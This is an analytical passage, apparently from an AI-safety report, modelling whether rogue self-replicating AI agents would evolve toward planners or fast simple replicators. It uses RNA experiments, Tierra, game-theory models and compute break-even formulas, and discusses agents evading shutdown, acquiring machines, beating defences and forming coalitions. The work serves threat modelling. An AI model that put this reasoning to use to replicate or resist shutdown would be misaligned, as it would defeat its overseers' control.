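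In the smallest game, the best sophisticated strategy takes over the population if α is between 1 and 3. With A possible actions at each move, the upper limit is A² − 1. The result still holds if sophisticated players lose a small enough fixed amount of payoff in every game, whereas in an earlier model by Stahl less sophisticated players could survive if they were lucky. Robalino and Robson don't say how small the loss must be, but a plausible threshold is the average payoff per game that naive players lose because they keep making mistakes in new games. Naive players also have to remember whole games rather than pairs of outcomes, so if memory takes a lot of resources, sophistication may even use fewer resources overall.

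Outside that range, the compute that sophistication requires can outweigh its benefit. If new situations arise slowly, naive players have already met nearly all of them and may do just as well without the extra compute. If new situations arise too quickly, nobody can learn the others' preferences in time, and sophisticated players devote compute to an ability they cannot use. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, draw the broader lesson that evolution leaves a choice to the individual when local conditions are too new or too brief for the right response to have evolved.

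The model covers only part of what a rogue planner would do. Saving for a yearly contract, for example, depends more on predicting its own income than on knowing anyone else's preferences. The theorem also describes the long run, so it does not show whether sophisticated players would survive a learning period that put them at a disadvantage while people were shutting copies down. But a rogue agent would have to deal with many people and companies whose preferences it could learn. If it knew that a hosting company cared mainly about prompt payment, it could predict how the company would respond to an offer the agent had never made before.

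A simple replicator built on a language model might routinely pay early without predicting anyone's response, because it can draw on what people have written. The naive players start with no such knowledge, so a planner would probably have a smaller advantage over this kind of replicator than the sophisticated players have over the naive ones.

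## The case that selection favours simple, fast replicators

Suppose a simple replicator doubles its numbers every week, while a planner running on the same model takes 10% longer to make each copy and so doubles every 7.7 days. If each starts from one copy, after 20 weeks the simple replicator has about a million copies and the planner about 300,000. Unless the planner loses fewer copies or finds better places to put them, it falls further behind every week.

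The same arithmetic applies to everything else an agent carries, such as larger weights or extra checks. If a part does not help the agent make or keep copies, a lineage that loses it grows slightly faster. Complex agents are also vulnerable to parasites, because other replicators may be able to use a complex agent's tools without carrying them.

Stanisław Lem built a novel on a similar idea in 1964. In *The Invincible*, a spaceship's crew lands on the planet Regis III and meets swarms of tiny metal "flies". A scientist in the crew guesses that another civilisation's ship landed there millions of years ago, and that its crew died but its machines went on building new machines and competing with each other. The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles explains in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* that the flies won because the machines ran on sunlight and smaller ones needed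 less of it. Evolution therefore favoured ever smaller machines that overcame their rivals by swarming rather than by intellect. Each fly is nearly identical to the others and easy to replace, whereas the humans have to decide whether to risk another life to find out what happened to four missing men.

Lem's story is fiction, but biologists have since run real experiments in which replicators compete mainly on speed.

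### Molecules selected for speed

Q-beta is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a strand of RNA, which an enzyme called a replicase copies. In nature the strand must carry genes for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, because without them it could not get from one bacterium to the next and multiply there. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to the RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

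The researchers put the RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and the building blocks for new strands. After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the mixture to another tube with fresh enzyme and building blocks, and they repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the time in each tube to 15 minutes, then 10, 7 and finally 5, so that the strands that finished first had the best chance of reaching the next tube.

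After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect a bacterium. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83% of their original length. The new RNA took up building blocks 2.6 times as fast as the original, and each strand needed only 17% as many, so it produced new strands about 15 times as fast (2.6 divided by 0.17). Shortness alone would have made it about six times as fast. Mills and colleagues suggest that the remaining RNA also worked better with the enzyme than the original did.

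Later accounts often describe greater shrinkage. *Viruses and Evolution*, for example, says the RNA went from 4,217 units to 218 in 74 generations, which would be a loss of 95%.

Selection favoured shorter strands only if they could still be copied. Random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete a round of copying. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final strand had lost all its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. A stripped-down rogue agent would likewise have to keep whatever it needs to get a copy running, though the RNA in these tubes needed very little.

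### Programs that use other programs' code

The biologist Thomas Ray tried something similar with software. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and put one copy in the memory. Tierra ran each program for a short turn and occasionally introduced an error. When the memory was about 80% full, it began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made many mistakes were deleted sooner.

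In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind came from a single error. The original program measured its own length by looking for markers at its beginning and end, and the error turned a marker in the middle into an end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and made offspring of that length, which lacked the copying code. A program could run its neighbours' code but not overwrite it, so the short offspring copied themselves with the code of any full-length program nearby. They did not harm the host directly, but they competed with it for space and time, and they had an advantage because they had less to copy.

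Other programs then evolved in response to the parasites, and to each other:

| Program | Instructions | How it gets copied |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| First parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code; the first parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Can live off the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own code and makes parasites copy it too |
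| Social program | 61 | Needs a similar program next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and diverts their copying to itself |

Tierra is probably the best evidence that simple replicators can do without foresight. None of its programs compared two possible actions, yet blind variation produced parasitism, resistance, a way round the resistance, and a form of cooperation. One cheater program, about a third of the ancestor's length, lived off programs that were also shorter than the ancestor.

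The table also includes a case that counts against the view that shorter programs do better. The hyper-parasites were as long as the ancestor, and they drove the parasites to extinction. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite used its processing time to copy the hyper-parasite. The extra code gained the hyper-parasites more processing time than it used.

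Parasites also depend on their hosts. When Ray switched off mutation and kept the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite together, the parasites multiplied until hosts were scarce, then failed to find copying code and died off, and the hosts recovered. In another trial, he put together hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the trial with the parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own. The parasite had somehow kept the shorter hosts from eliminating several of the longer ones.

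Even without parasites, a small saving did not always decide which program survived. A 79-instruction program eliminated a 93-instruction one. It also quickly eliminated an inefficient 89-instruction program that needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself. But it gained no clear advantage over most programs that were only a few instructions longer. Tierra held only a few hundred programs at a time, and a saving of a few per cent may matter more in a larger population.

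How easily parasites arise depends partly on the copying machinery. The Q-beta replicase is known for producing short, fast-copying "RNA parasites" even without added RNA. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors* reports the same test with the replicase of another virus, MS2, and found none after 75 minutes. A planner that shared tools and machines freely with other agents would be more exposed to parasites than one that kept them to itself.

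AI agents can already do something like what parasites do by running on a model that someone else hosts instead of carrying the weights themselves. Such an agent is small and quick to copy, but it stops when the host closes the account. This happened after about a day to the network of hijacked machines that Google's analysts described.

### Would anyone build a fast replicator?

In a forum thread among AI safety researchers, *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2019) asked whether AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. He doubted that they must, but he did not find this very reassuring. He wrote that an AI might wipe people out like "grey goo", the hypothetical self-copying machines that turn all matter into more of themselves. Such an AI could be extremely well adapted to conditions on Earth without having a model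 of the world or any way to plan.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked in the comments why anyone should worry about systems like that. Krueger answered that intelligence is only one of the features that let one life form outcompete another. His example was a goo that could use any matter and doubled every minute, which would consume the Earth in less than a day. At that rate, a kilogram of goo would reach the mass of the planet in 83 doublings, or less than an hour and a half. Krueger acknowledged that his figure ignores transport. In practice, most of the goo would soon be surrounded by more goo, and its growth would depend on how fast it could reach fresh material.

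Shah replied that developers are trying very hard to make AI systems more intelligent and are not trying to make them replicate as fast as possible, so intelligence is the main thing to worry about. He added that many things could conceivably outcompete humans, but he would not change what he did unless someone could point to a specific one that might plausibly exist. Krueger said he was still somewhat concerned, because open-ended AI systems operating in the real world might create replicators by accident or through indifference, and people might not notice in time.

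Shah's point applies more to how a rogue population would start than to how it would end up. Its first members would probably be intelligent, because developers build intelligent agents. But the population could lose that intelligence if it stopped helping them multiply, just as the Q-beta RNA lost genes that it had needed in nature. The accident Krueger described is also less necessary than it was in 2019, because Conway Research has now deliberately built agents that can copy themselves.

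Krueger suggests in the original post that random changes and evolutionary pressure might make AI systems more rational than they could become by improving themselves. He does not claim that selection must favour simplicity. The thread therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that a replicator can be dangerous without being intelligent.

### What the experimenters supplied

A rogue planner would use foresight mainly to get machines, pay for them and avoid losing them. The replicators in these experiments didn't face those problems. Mills and colleagues supplied the building blocks, the fresh tubes and the enzyme, which, as *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, did the copying. They also left behind 92% of the mixture at every transfer, and a strand could guard against this loss only by multiplying faster beforehand. In Tierra, Ray says, processing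 time was shared fairly evenly among programs, and memory was uniform and always available. Lem's flies lived on sunlight, which they didn't have to find or buy.

Foresight had no benefit in any of these settings, so simpler replicators would have outcompeted a planner for the same reason that the virus lost the genes for its coat. The experiments are good evidence that selection removes abilities that have stopped being useful, but they can't show whether planning would be useful to a rogue agent.

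*Constructive Approaches* also describes a later version of the RNA experiment, in which researchers added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers the RNA had three mutations and resisted the chemical better than the original did. Selection could therefore produce a defence when the replicators needed one, but a fixed defence was enough because the threat was the same in every tube. Selection would still favour simple replicators wherever the people trying to shut them down keep doing the same thing.

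Whether selection in Tierra favoured short programs depended on how Ray allocated processor time. If every program gets equal time, one that is twice as long makes roughly half as many copies, so selection favours short programs. If time is proportional to length, the longer program copies itself no more slowly. In runs with proportional time, programs stayed near their original length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then programs about 400 to 800 instructions long abruptly replaced them. Two communities later died out after evolving still longer programs, probably because the error rate was too high for programs of that length to copy themselves accurately. Length is a poor measure of intelligence, and Ray later wrote in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation* (1998) that complexity in Tierra had increased only modestly.

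Whether selection favours simple rogue agents depends partly on whether more capable copies get more compute. Extra abilities mostly slow a copy down if each copy is limited to one small machine, but they can pay for themselves if a capable copy can earn enough to rent several machines, as Conway Research's agents might.

### Tierra on a real network

Ray's next project came closer to the conditions that a rogue agent would face. *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) describes running Tierra on about 150 real computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. Tierra used only spare processing time, so its speed on each machine varied with what the owner was doing, and it stopped for ten minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. At random intervals, an "apocalypse" killed every program on a machine, so any lineage that stayed on one machine eventually died out.

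This time the original program could gather information before it moved. Ray explains in *Evolution of Complexity* that it had ten parts, which he calls cells, running in parallel. Two did the copying. The other eight each examined a different machine, and together they identified the one with the best conditions for the program's offspring. This is a very shallow kind of foresight, but it does involve comparing several options by their likely results.

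Ray accidentally tested this ability in both a broken and a working form. In the first runs, bugs made the sensing code useless, and selection removed it. *Non-functional Sensory System* (1998) describes a typical result, a program that had lost its sensing genes, devoted 256 cells to copying and moved to other machines at random. This was enough to survive the apocalypse, since nobody could predict where it would strike. The program ran only 125 of the 4,352 bytes it copied each time, so it was not especially lean. With 256 cells sharing the work, the unused code apparently slowed the program too little for selection to remove that code.

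According to Sandra Blakeslee's *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, the programmer Joseph Hart then found the bugs. Ray's *Functional Sensory System* (1998) reports that once the sensors worked, the programs instead kept them indefinitely and evolved a wide variety of rules for choosing a machine. Ray later found that the sensing cells had divided into two types with different tasks.

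Of all these experiments, Network Tierra bears most directly on rogue agents, which would also start with an ability to plan that somebody else had built. The question is whether selection would keep that ability. In Network Tierra, selection kept the ability to compare machines when the information was accurate and the machines differed in ways that mattered. However, the system supplied the information, and nobody was hunting the programs. The result is little evidence about longer plans, which take more compute and are more often wrong.

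### How the internet compares

The open internet resembles the test tube in some ways. Anyone can download capable models and the software to run them, much as the RNA could rely on an enzyme it no longer had to encode. Rented machines of the same type are nearly interchangeable, so choosing carefully among them may gain little. An agent that could get such machines easily, and whose copies were easy to replace, would have good reason to copy itself without planning first and accept losing some copies.

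But somebody has to pay for the machines or gain access to them, and Air and colleagues expect finding suitable ones to be the main bottleneck. Prices and rules change, and people can alter their defences after discovering a copy. The replicators would also vary less than Spiegelman's RNA. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 review, attributes that RNA's rapid evolution to the replicase's high mutation rate. Computers normally copy files exactly, and selection can remove a planner's extra parts only if some working copies lack them.

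The losses on the internet would also be partly avoidable. Suppose simple replicators lose 40 of every 100 copies each week. If 35 of those disappear in sweeps that hit every agent alike, a planner can save at most five, and the extra time it spends on each copy could easily outweigh that gain. A planner has far more to gain if those 35 disappear because they missed a payment or drew attention.

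## The case that neither wins for good

Agents are part of each other's environment, so there may be no type that gets ahead and stays there, contrary to the cases for planners and for simple replicators. If planning helps an agent less when many others plan too, planners could spread through a population of simple replicators without ever replacing them.

Biologists call this pattern *negative frequency dependence*: a type does better the rarer it is. *The evolution of personality disorders* describes an example in coho salmon. Large males fight for access to the females' eggs, while small males hide behind rocks and sneak in. Sneakers do well while they are rare because they reproduce without fighting, but when there are many, they get in each other's way and their numbers fall. Both kinds of male therefore persist.

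Rogue agents could end up in the same position. Suppose that for every 100 agents, five unusually cheap machines become available each week, and only planners find them. Simple replicators grow by 20% a week. Planners would grow by only 10% without the cheap machines, because planning uses compute, but each machine lets them make one extra copy. If 10 in every 100 agents are planners, the five machines raise their growth to 60%. If 80 are planners, the same machines raise it only to about 16%, and the simple replicators grow faster. The two rates are equal when half the agents are planners, and selection pushes the population back towards that mix whether planners are above or below half.

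*Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes a similar model of animals choosing between two feeding patches. Responsive animals use resources to check which patch is better, and unresponsive ones always do what works on average. The better patch gets more crowded as more animals check, so each one gains less from checking.

Neither type wins if the population settles into a stable mix. The population could also cycle, with each type's success creating the conditions for the other's return.

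### Storing food or eating it at once

Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, simulated a population of foraging agents in which planning competes directly with habit. Each agent loses a fixed amount of energy at every step and gains some when it eats, but each extra bite adds less than the one before.

At each step an agent acts either automatically or in a way the researchers call controlled, which amounts to planning. An automatic agent eats all the food it has just found. A planning agent works out how much to eat now and how much to store, based on its current energy, its stored food and how often it has been finding food. Given the same food, a planning agent's energy is steadier and higher on average. But planning is slow, so when an automatic agent and a planning agent reach the same food at the same time, the automatic agent gets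 all of it.

Each agent inherits a number, C, which is the probability that it plans at any given step. C starts at 0 for every agent, so at first none plan. The simulation uses the standard Wright-Fisher process, which fills each place in a new generation by drawing a parent at random, with probability proportional to the parent's energy. One new agent in 20 mutates, which raises or lowers its C by 0.02. A line of agents therefore needs at least 50 mutations to get from never planning to always planning.

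The researchers compared three levels of richness, with a 0.005, 0.025 or 0.125 chance of finding food at each step, or about one meal every 200, 40 or 8 steps. They ran each combination of richness and population size for 100,000 generations.

Crowding favoured automatic agents, because in a larger population more agents reached the same food together. Abundant food favoured them too, because storing food is of little use when the next meal is always near. Planning could persist in larger populations when food was scarcer. In richer environments, populations of certain sizes settled on an intermediate C, with each agent planning some of the time.

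If this carries over to rogue agents, planners would do best when machines are hard to get and few other agents compete for them. Fierce competition would favour the simple replicators, contrary to the common intuition that competition rewards intelligence.

### How planners can help their rivals

In those runs, population size and the richness of the environment were fixed. Tomlin and colleagues then let the agents' success change each in turn.

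In the first setup, the population grew when its average energy was above a threshold and shrank when it was below. With a low threshold, small populations evolved to plan a lot, which raised their energy and made them grow. Growth brought more contests over food, and planning declined again.

With a high threshold, only planners used food efficiently enough to keep the population from shrinking. Small populations died out before planning could evolve, but large ones took long enough to shrink that planning evolved and took over almost completely. The researchers add that automatic agents could still invade from outside.

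In the other set of runs, the population stayed at 10,000 and the environment grew richer whenever the agents had both enough energy and enough planning. This represented inventions, which take spare resources as well as thought. In very lean environments the agents never had enough energy to improve anything, and in rich ones planning never evolved. In environments between these extremes, some populations cycled between planning and automatic behaviour. Planning spread and made food more plentiful, so storing it mattered less and automatic agents took over. Without enough planners the environment became lean again, and planning returned.

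The automatic agents in these cycles are *free-riding*, meaning that they benefit from something others produce without contributing to it. Rogue simple replicators could do the same if planners wrote better software for setting up copies and left it where other agents could run it. The parasites in Tierra did something similar when they ran their hosts' copying code.

### Four outcomes in a fixed environment

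The simulation was too complex for anyone to work out exactly why it cycled. Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, therefore replaced it with equations. Let x be the share of planners, ρ (rho) the basic chance of finding food at each step, and β (beta) the advantage that automatic agents have in getting it. The fitness of each type is then

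automatic agents: ρ(1 + βx) / (1 + a)

planners: q / (a + q), where q = ρ(1 − β(1 − x))

Here q is a planner's chance of getting food at each step, and a sets how quickly extra food loses its value. When a is small, a large meal is worth little more than a modest one, so it pays to spread meals out. The share of planners rises whenever their fitness is above the population's average. Four main outcomes are possible:

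| | Small speed advantage | Large speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Food is scarce | Planners take over | The starting mix decides |
| Food is plentiful | Both types persist | Automatic agents take over |

For example, when a is 0.15, ρ is 0.8 and β is 0.25, food is plentiful and automatic agents are only slightly better than planners at getting it. A rare planner has a fitness of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the automatic agents around it. When nearly everyone plans, a planner's fitness is 0.84, but a rare automatic agent's is 0.87. The population settles at about 80% planners.

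When food is scarce (ρ of 0.1) and the speed advantage is large (β of 0.9), planners die out if they start below about 6% of the population and take over if they start above it. As planners replace automatic agents, contests become less one-sided and both types get more food. The extra food helps planners much more when they are hungry than when they are well fed.

The starting mix could matter for a rogue population if, as seems likely, its first members were planners. In a harsh environment, they might keep simple replicators out just because they were there first, even if planners arriving later could not have spread among established simple replicators.

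### Why cycles need a delay

None of these fixed environments can produce a cycle. At a given share of planners, selection always pushes that share in the same direction, so it can move towards a resting point but can never go past it and come back. Cycles became possible when Toupo and colleagues let the share of planners change the environment, but only if the environment responded slowly. In one example, planners made the population denser, which increased the speed advantage of automatic agents. The share of planners cycled only when the delay was longer than about 104 of the model's time units. In another, planners made food more plentiful, and the delay had to be longer than about 446 time units.

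Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, removed the food altogether to find out what such cycles require. In their simplest model, the payoffs are

planners: 1 − c − w(1 − x)

automatic agents: 1 − p

Planning carries a fixed penalty c, and planners suffer an extra harm w when everyone around them is automatic. The disadvantage of not planning, p, moves towards 1 − x with a delay of τ (tau), so it shrinks as planners become common.

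If c and w add up to more than 1, planning can never spread. If they add up to less than 1, both types persist, and the resting point is a planner share of (1 − c − w)/(1 − w). The population cycles around that point instead of settling there if

τ > (1 − w)² / (cw(1 − c − w))

With c at 0.5 and w at 0.15, the resting point is 41% planners, and the delay has to exceed 27.5 for the population to cycle. Rand and colleagues ran this case with a delay of 50. Planners spread through a mostly automatic population in a harsh environment. Conditions improved only after a delay, so planners were far above 41% by the time planning was no longer worth the compute. Automatic agents then spread and overshot too, because conditions also took time to worsen. Average fitness crashed, and the cycle began again.

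Rand and colleagues found cycles in five more complex versions too, including one in which each agent mixed planning with habit and one in which the population could grow and shrink. In another version, planners profited from automatic agents, and the environment improved or deteriorated depending on whether planners passed a threshold. That population cycled only if the environment responded quickly, so a delay was not always necessary for cycles.

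This support is less independent than it seems, because David Rand and Jonathan Cohen co-authored all the papers in this line of work. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) notes that researchers have rarely reported lasting cycles in models where a game and its environment affect each other, though it also links such cycles to a difference in speed between the game and the environment. Coexistence has broader support. Rand and colleagues cite earlier models in which flexible and inflexible agents persisted together without cycling. In *Perceptual rationality*, a more recent model, individuals with fixed strategies persisted alongside others that switched with the context.

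Whether a rogue population would cycle depends on how fast its mix of planners and simple replicators changes compared with how fast its environment does. If planners outgrew simple replicators by one percentage point a week, the ratio of planners to simple replicators would take well over a year to double. Defences and prices would adjust long before that, and the population would probably settle into a mix. If the gap were 50 points, the ratio would double in about two weeks, and even defences that changed every month would lag behind.

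A cycle could also end for good. In the equations, planners can recover even after their share falls to one in a billion. Rand and colleagues point out that a real population is finite, so a type may die out when its share is lowest unless mutation or migration brings it back. Mutation is unlikely to turn a fixed routine back into a planner, so new planners would probably have to come from outside, for example from newly escaped agents.

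### Who shares the benefits

Planners suffer less from free-riding if the benefits they create stay close to them. Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, tested this by placing 100 agents in a ring. They varied whether an agent could meet everyone or only its two neighbours, whether its planning improved conditions for the whole population or only nearby, and whether it could copy the strategy of a successful agent anywhere or only of a successful neighbour. Copying in this model can also represent reproduction.

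When all agents shared one environment, there was always less planning, because improvements reached automatic agents everywhere. Wider contact reduced planning if automatic agents harmed planners, but could increase it if planners benefited from them. When agents could copy anyone, the whole population swung together. When they copied only their neighbours, groups of planners and automatic agents formed around the ring and cycled out of step, so it took a longer delay to produce swings of the same size in the whole population.

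The shared environment also produced more specialists. Some agents in it planned almost always and others almost never, while nearly every agent with a local environment planned some of the time. A rogue population might similarly include both planners and simple replicators.

Rogue agents would be close to the global end of all three scales, because they could place copies almost anywhere and would face many of the same prices and defences. In this model, those conditions lead to less planning overall and to swings that affect everyone at once. Mosleh and colleagues warn that a fully connected population also has fewer pockets of planners from which planning could spread again after a crash.

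Planners can be the free-riders too. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had groups of four language models play ten rounds of a game in which each player either kept its points or put them into a pot. The pot doubled and the players shared it equally. Groups made up entirely of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of its reasoning model o1 earned 740, because o1 usually kept its points. But in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. These models are old now, and the effect was far smaller in some other models. In a one-round version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 of 100 trials without extended thinking and in 93 of 100 with it.

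Selection within a mixed group would still favour o1, because everyone receives the same share of the pot and a player that contributes nothing also keeps its own points. The whole group would grow poorer as reasoners became more common, but they would keep their advantage over the others, and only competition between groups could limit their spread. This is therefore not negative frequency dependence, which requires the relative advantage of planners to shrink as they spread.

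The same distinction limits what Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, can show about selection. Johnson had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with limited capacity. Populations with more varied models and more learning generally overloaded it more often than the simplest populations when it had room for fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it had room for more. But overload measures harm to the group, and some individual agents did very well in overloaded systems. With room for only one agent, those that followed their model's forecast won 84% of the time in a system that was overloaded 92% of the time. The comparison also favours the simplest population, because Johnson calculated that population's results by assuming that each agent tried to use the resource with a probability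 equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, while agents in the other populations never learned the capacity.

### When it pays to be visibly short-sighted

In the models of food and feedback, planning either slows agents down or carries a direct penalty. Heller (2015), in *Three steps ahead*, found a way for short-sighted agents to survive even when foresight has neither drawback.

Two players play many rounds, and in each round each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets A points, where A is more than 1. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets A + 1 and the other gets nothing. This is a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, because defecting always earns a player one more point in the current round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

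No player knows at first when the series will end. A player that looks n steps ahead finds out when n rounds are left. Players can inherit any value of n, and each has a probability p of seeing how far ahead its opponent looks.

In the equilibrium Heller describes, players cooperate while the end is far off, and everyone defects in the last round. Three-step players also defect in the second-last round. If they see that their opponent is another three-step player, they start defecting one round earlier, because they expect that opponent to defect soon. They wait if the opponent is a one-step player, because it will cooperate until the last round.

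Visible short sight therefore works as a commitment. A one-step player cannot plan an early defection, and opponents that can see this keep cooperating for longer. With A at 5, p at one half and free foresight, the players earn the following in the third-last and second-last rounds together:

| | Against a one-step player | Against a three-step player | Average in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step player | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
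| Three-step player | 11 | 4 | 7.5 |

Each type does better than the other when rare, so the population settles at half and half. If looking three steps ahead lowers a player's payoff by c, the share of three-step players is (1 − c) / (p(A − 1)).

This mix is essentially an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a strategy or fixed mix of strategies that no rare alternative can invade once the population has adopted it. Heller uses a slightly weaker version that allows for occasional mistakes. If foresight carries no penalty, players who look further ahead can drift into the population, but they behave just like three-step players and do not displace the short-sighted ones.

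The result requires players to see each other's foresight sometimes but not too often. When foresight is free, p must lie between A/(A − 1)² and (A − 1)/A (0.31 and 0.8 in the example). Below that range, short-sighted players gain too little from being seen as harmless. Above it, players compete to defect earlier and earlier. Some earlier models, such as Stahl's, correspond to the extremes, in which players never or always see each other's foresight.

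If players can fake any level of foresight without effort, everyone ends up defecting from the start. If faking and detecting both take effort, the mix can survive, with the three-step players pretending to be one-step players. The game has other stable outcomes, including one in which everyone is short-sighted and always defects. Heller's mix is the only stable outcome in which players cooperate early on, as long as A is more than 3 and foresight does not reduce a player's payoff too much.

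Rogue agents that traded with each other or shared machines might play games like this, and they would have some clues to each other's foresight, such as response time. In Li and Shirado's tests, o1 took about 26 seconds to answer and GPT-4o took about 2. But Heller's result covers only situations in which looking ahead destroys cooperation. An agent trying to keep its server running mostly deals with bills and shutdowns, where being visibly short-sighted does not help it.

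### Errors that grow with each step

In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) also found a limit on foresight, even though their model didn't penalise it. Two players take turns in their game. On each turn, a player either takes the larger part of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which doubles the pot. The pot starts at 0.5 and can double six times. If both players always pass, the first gets 25.6 and the second 6.4.

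The second player could get 12.8 by taking on the last turn, so a first player who expects this should take one turn earlier. A second player who expects that should take earlier still, and so on. Players who followed this reasoning back to the first turn, when there is almost nothing in the pot, died out.

The agents in the model made errors at each step of reasoning, at a rate the researchers had fitted to experiments on people. In the limit of a very large population, 60% of the agents ended up reasoning one step ahead, with errors that were always biased towards waiting for a bigger pot. The other 40% did not reason at all and aimed for their own highest payoff. Deeper reasoning did not spread, because each further step built on the errors of earlier steps.

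This mix is not guaranteed. In populations of 100 under strong selection, the biased one-step reasoners took over completely. When the error rate was set to a lower value fitted to a different experiment, most agents reasoned two steps ahead. More reliable AI agents might therefore plan further ahead before errors made planning useless, and a planner that could check its predictions along the way might plan even further.

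### Would planners always lose the race?

The results of the food models depend heavily on the speed of automatic agents. Tomlin and colleagues varied how often automatic agents won contests and got similar results as long as these agents won more than half. If automatic agents have no advantage, β is 0 in Toupo and colleagues' equations. Crowding then no longer puts planners at a disadvantage, and they have higher fitness than automatic agents whenever finding food is less than certain.

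Rogue simple replicators would have this advantage if several agents were racing for the same machine and a lead of a few seconds was enough to get it. The advantage would be much smaller if planners could look for machines that nobody else wanted, or decide in advance what to do when a machine became available.

Tomlin's agents also cannot choose *when* to plan. An agent with a C of 0.5 is as likely to stop and plan during a contest as when it is alone with its food. An agent that switched off its planning during contests could avoid most of the penalty. On the other hand, the model favours planners by giving them the best possible plan for eating and storing food. The researchers say that almost certainly no real agent could work out this plan.

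A different weakness of the 2017 model is its assumption that the advantage of planning falls to zero once everyone plans. Under that assumption, planners can never take over completely if planning carries any penalty. If planning kept an advantage larger than that penalty, they could take over and stay.

For rogue agents, the advantage of planning might even grow as planners spread. Planners in these models make the environment easier for everyone, but a successful rogue population would give people a reason to improve their defences, and the new defences might mainly catch agents that follow a fixed routine. If so, the population would be more likely to end up with one type than to cycle.

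### Planners that foresee their own effects

The planners in these models predict how much food they will find, but not how their own success will affect the population. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that agents able to anticipate these effects might keep planning at a higher level and make the population more stable. For example, a rogue planner might foresee that further growth would lead to damaging competition for machines, and stop making copies first.

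Planners may see this problem and still fail to solve it, because if one holds back, its rivals can take the machines it leaves free, and the planner's share of the population falls. Selection would favour this restraint only if the planners that practised it received enough of the benefit, which they might do by keeping their tools and machines to themselves. Rand and colleagues also mention coalitions and institutions that reward planning or penalise automatic agents, which could reduce the disadvantage of planning as planners became common. Copies of a single agent might form such a coalition more easily than strangers, particularly if one of them planned for the rest.

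## What planning costs and what it must return

In the models of food and feedback, the researchers choose the penalty for planning. For an agent on a compute budget, the penalty depends on how much of the budget planning uses, so we can work out how good the plans have to be.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a simple replicator makes b new copies per existing copy in each period and loses a share m of its copies, so that it grows by b − m. A planner with the same budget spends a share x of its compute on planning and has 1 − x left for making copies. If its plans make that remaining compute g times as productive, then

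planner's growth = (1 − x) × b × g − m

With equal losses, the planner grows faster only if g is greater than 1/(1 − x). An agent that spends 20% of its compute on planning has to get 25% more out of each remaining unit. At 50% it has to get twice as much, and at 80% five times as much. The agent that raised its planning from 10 units a day to 40 would have to do its other jobs one and a half times as well.

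The more often an agent already succeeds, the less planning can raise its success rate. If a simple replicator succeeds in a share p of its attempts, perfect planning can multiply its success by at most 1/p, so planning can help only if x, the share of compute it uses, is less than 1 − p. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy in 81% of its runs. To benefit, it would have to use less than 19% of its compute on planning, even if planning made it infallible. For Claude Opus 4, which succeeded in 6% of its runs, the limit would be 94%. More capable agents could gain more than this if planning also improved something other than the success rate, such as the price they pay for machines.

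The formula may overstate how much planning reduces copying, because it assumes that the number of copies is proportional to compute. If suitable machines are the main bottleneck, as Air and colleagues expect, an agent waiting for a machine can plan with compute that would otherwise sit idle. In an intermediate case, where making twice as many copies takes four times the compute, an agent that uses 20% of its compute for planning makes only 11% fewer copies.

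Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, ran an experiment with the same kind of trade-off. He gave each of 100 very small language models a budget of 40 trillion operations per generation. Each model's own training used part of the budget, and every offspring used one trillion of what was left:

offspring = (budget − training) / cost per offspring

The original model used 15.6 trillion operations on training and had 24 offspring, but only two were exact copies. A mutant that used 18.5 trillion had only 21 offspring, but 12 were exact copies. The mutant needed a 14% higher share of exact copies to match the original's total, and its share was almost seven times as high. Its descendants took over the population. The mutant used the extra compute to learn to copy accurately, not to plan, but the same calculation applies to planning.

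In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how little compute they used on training, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 places, and the population died out in the next generation. Speed therefore has to mean working copies per period, so b and g count only those.

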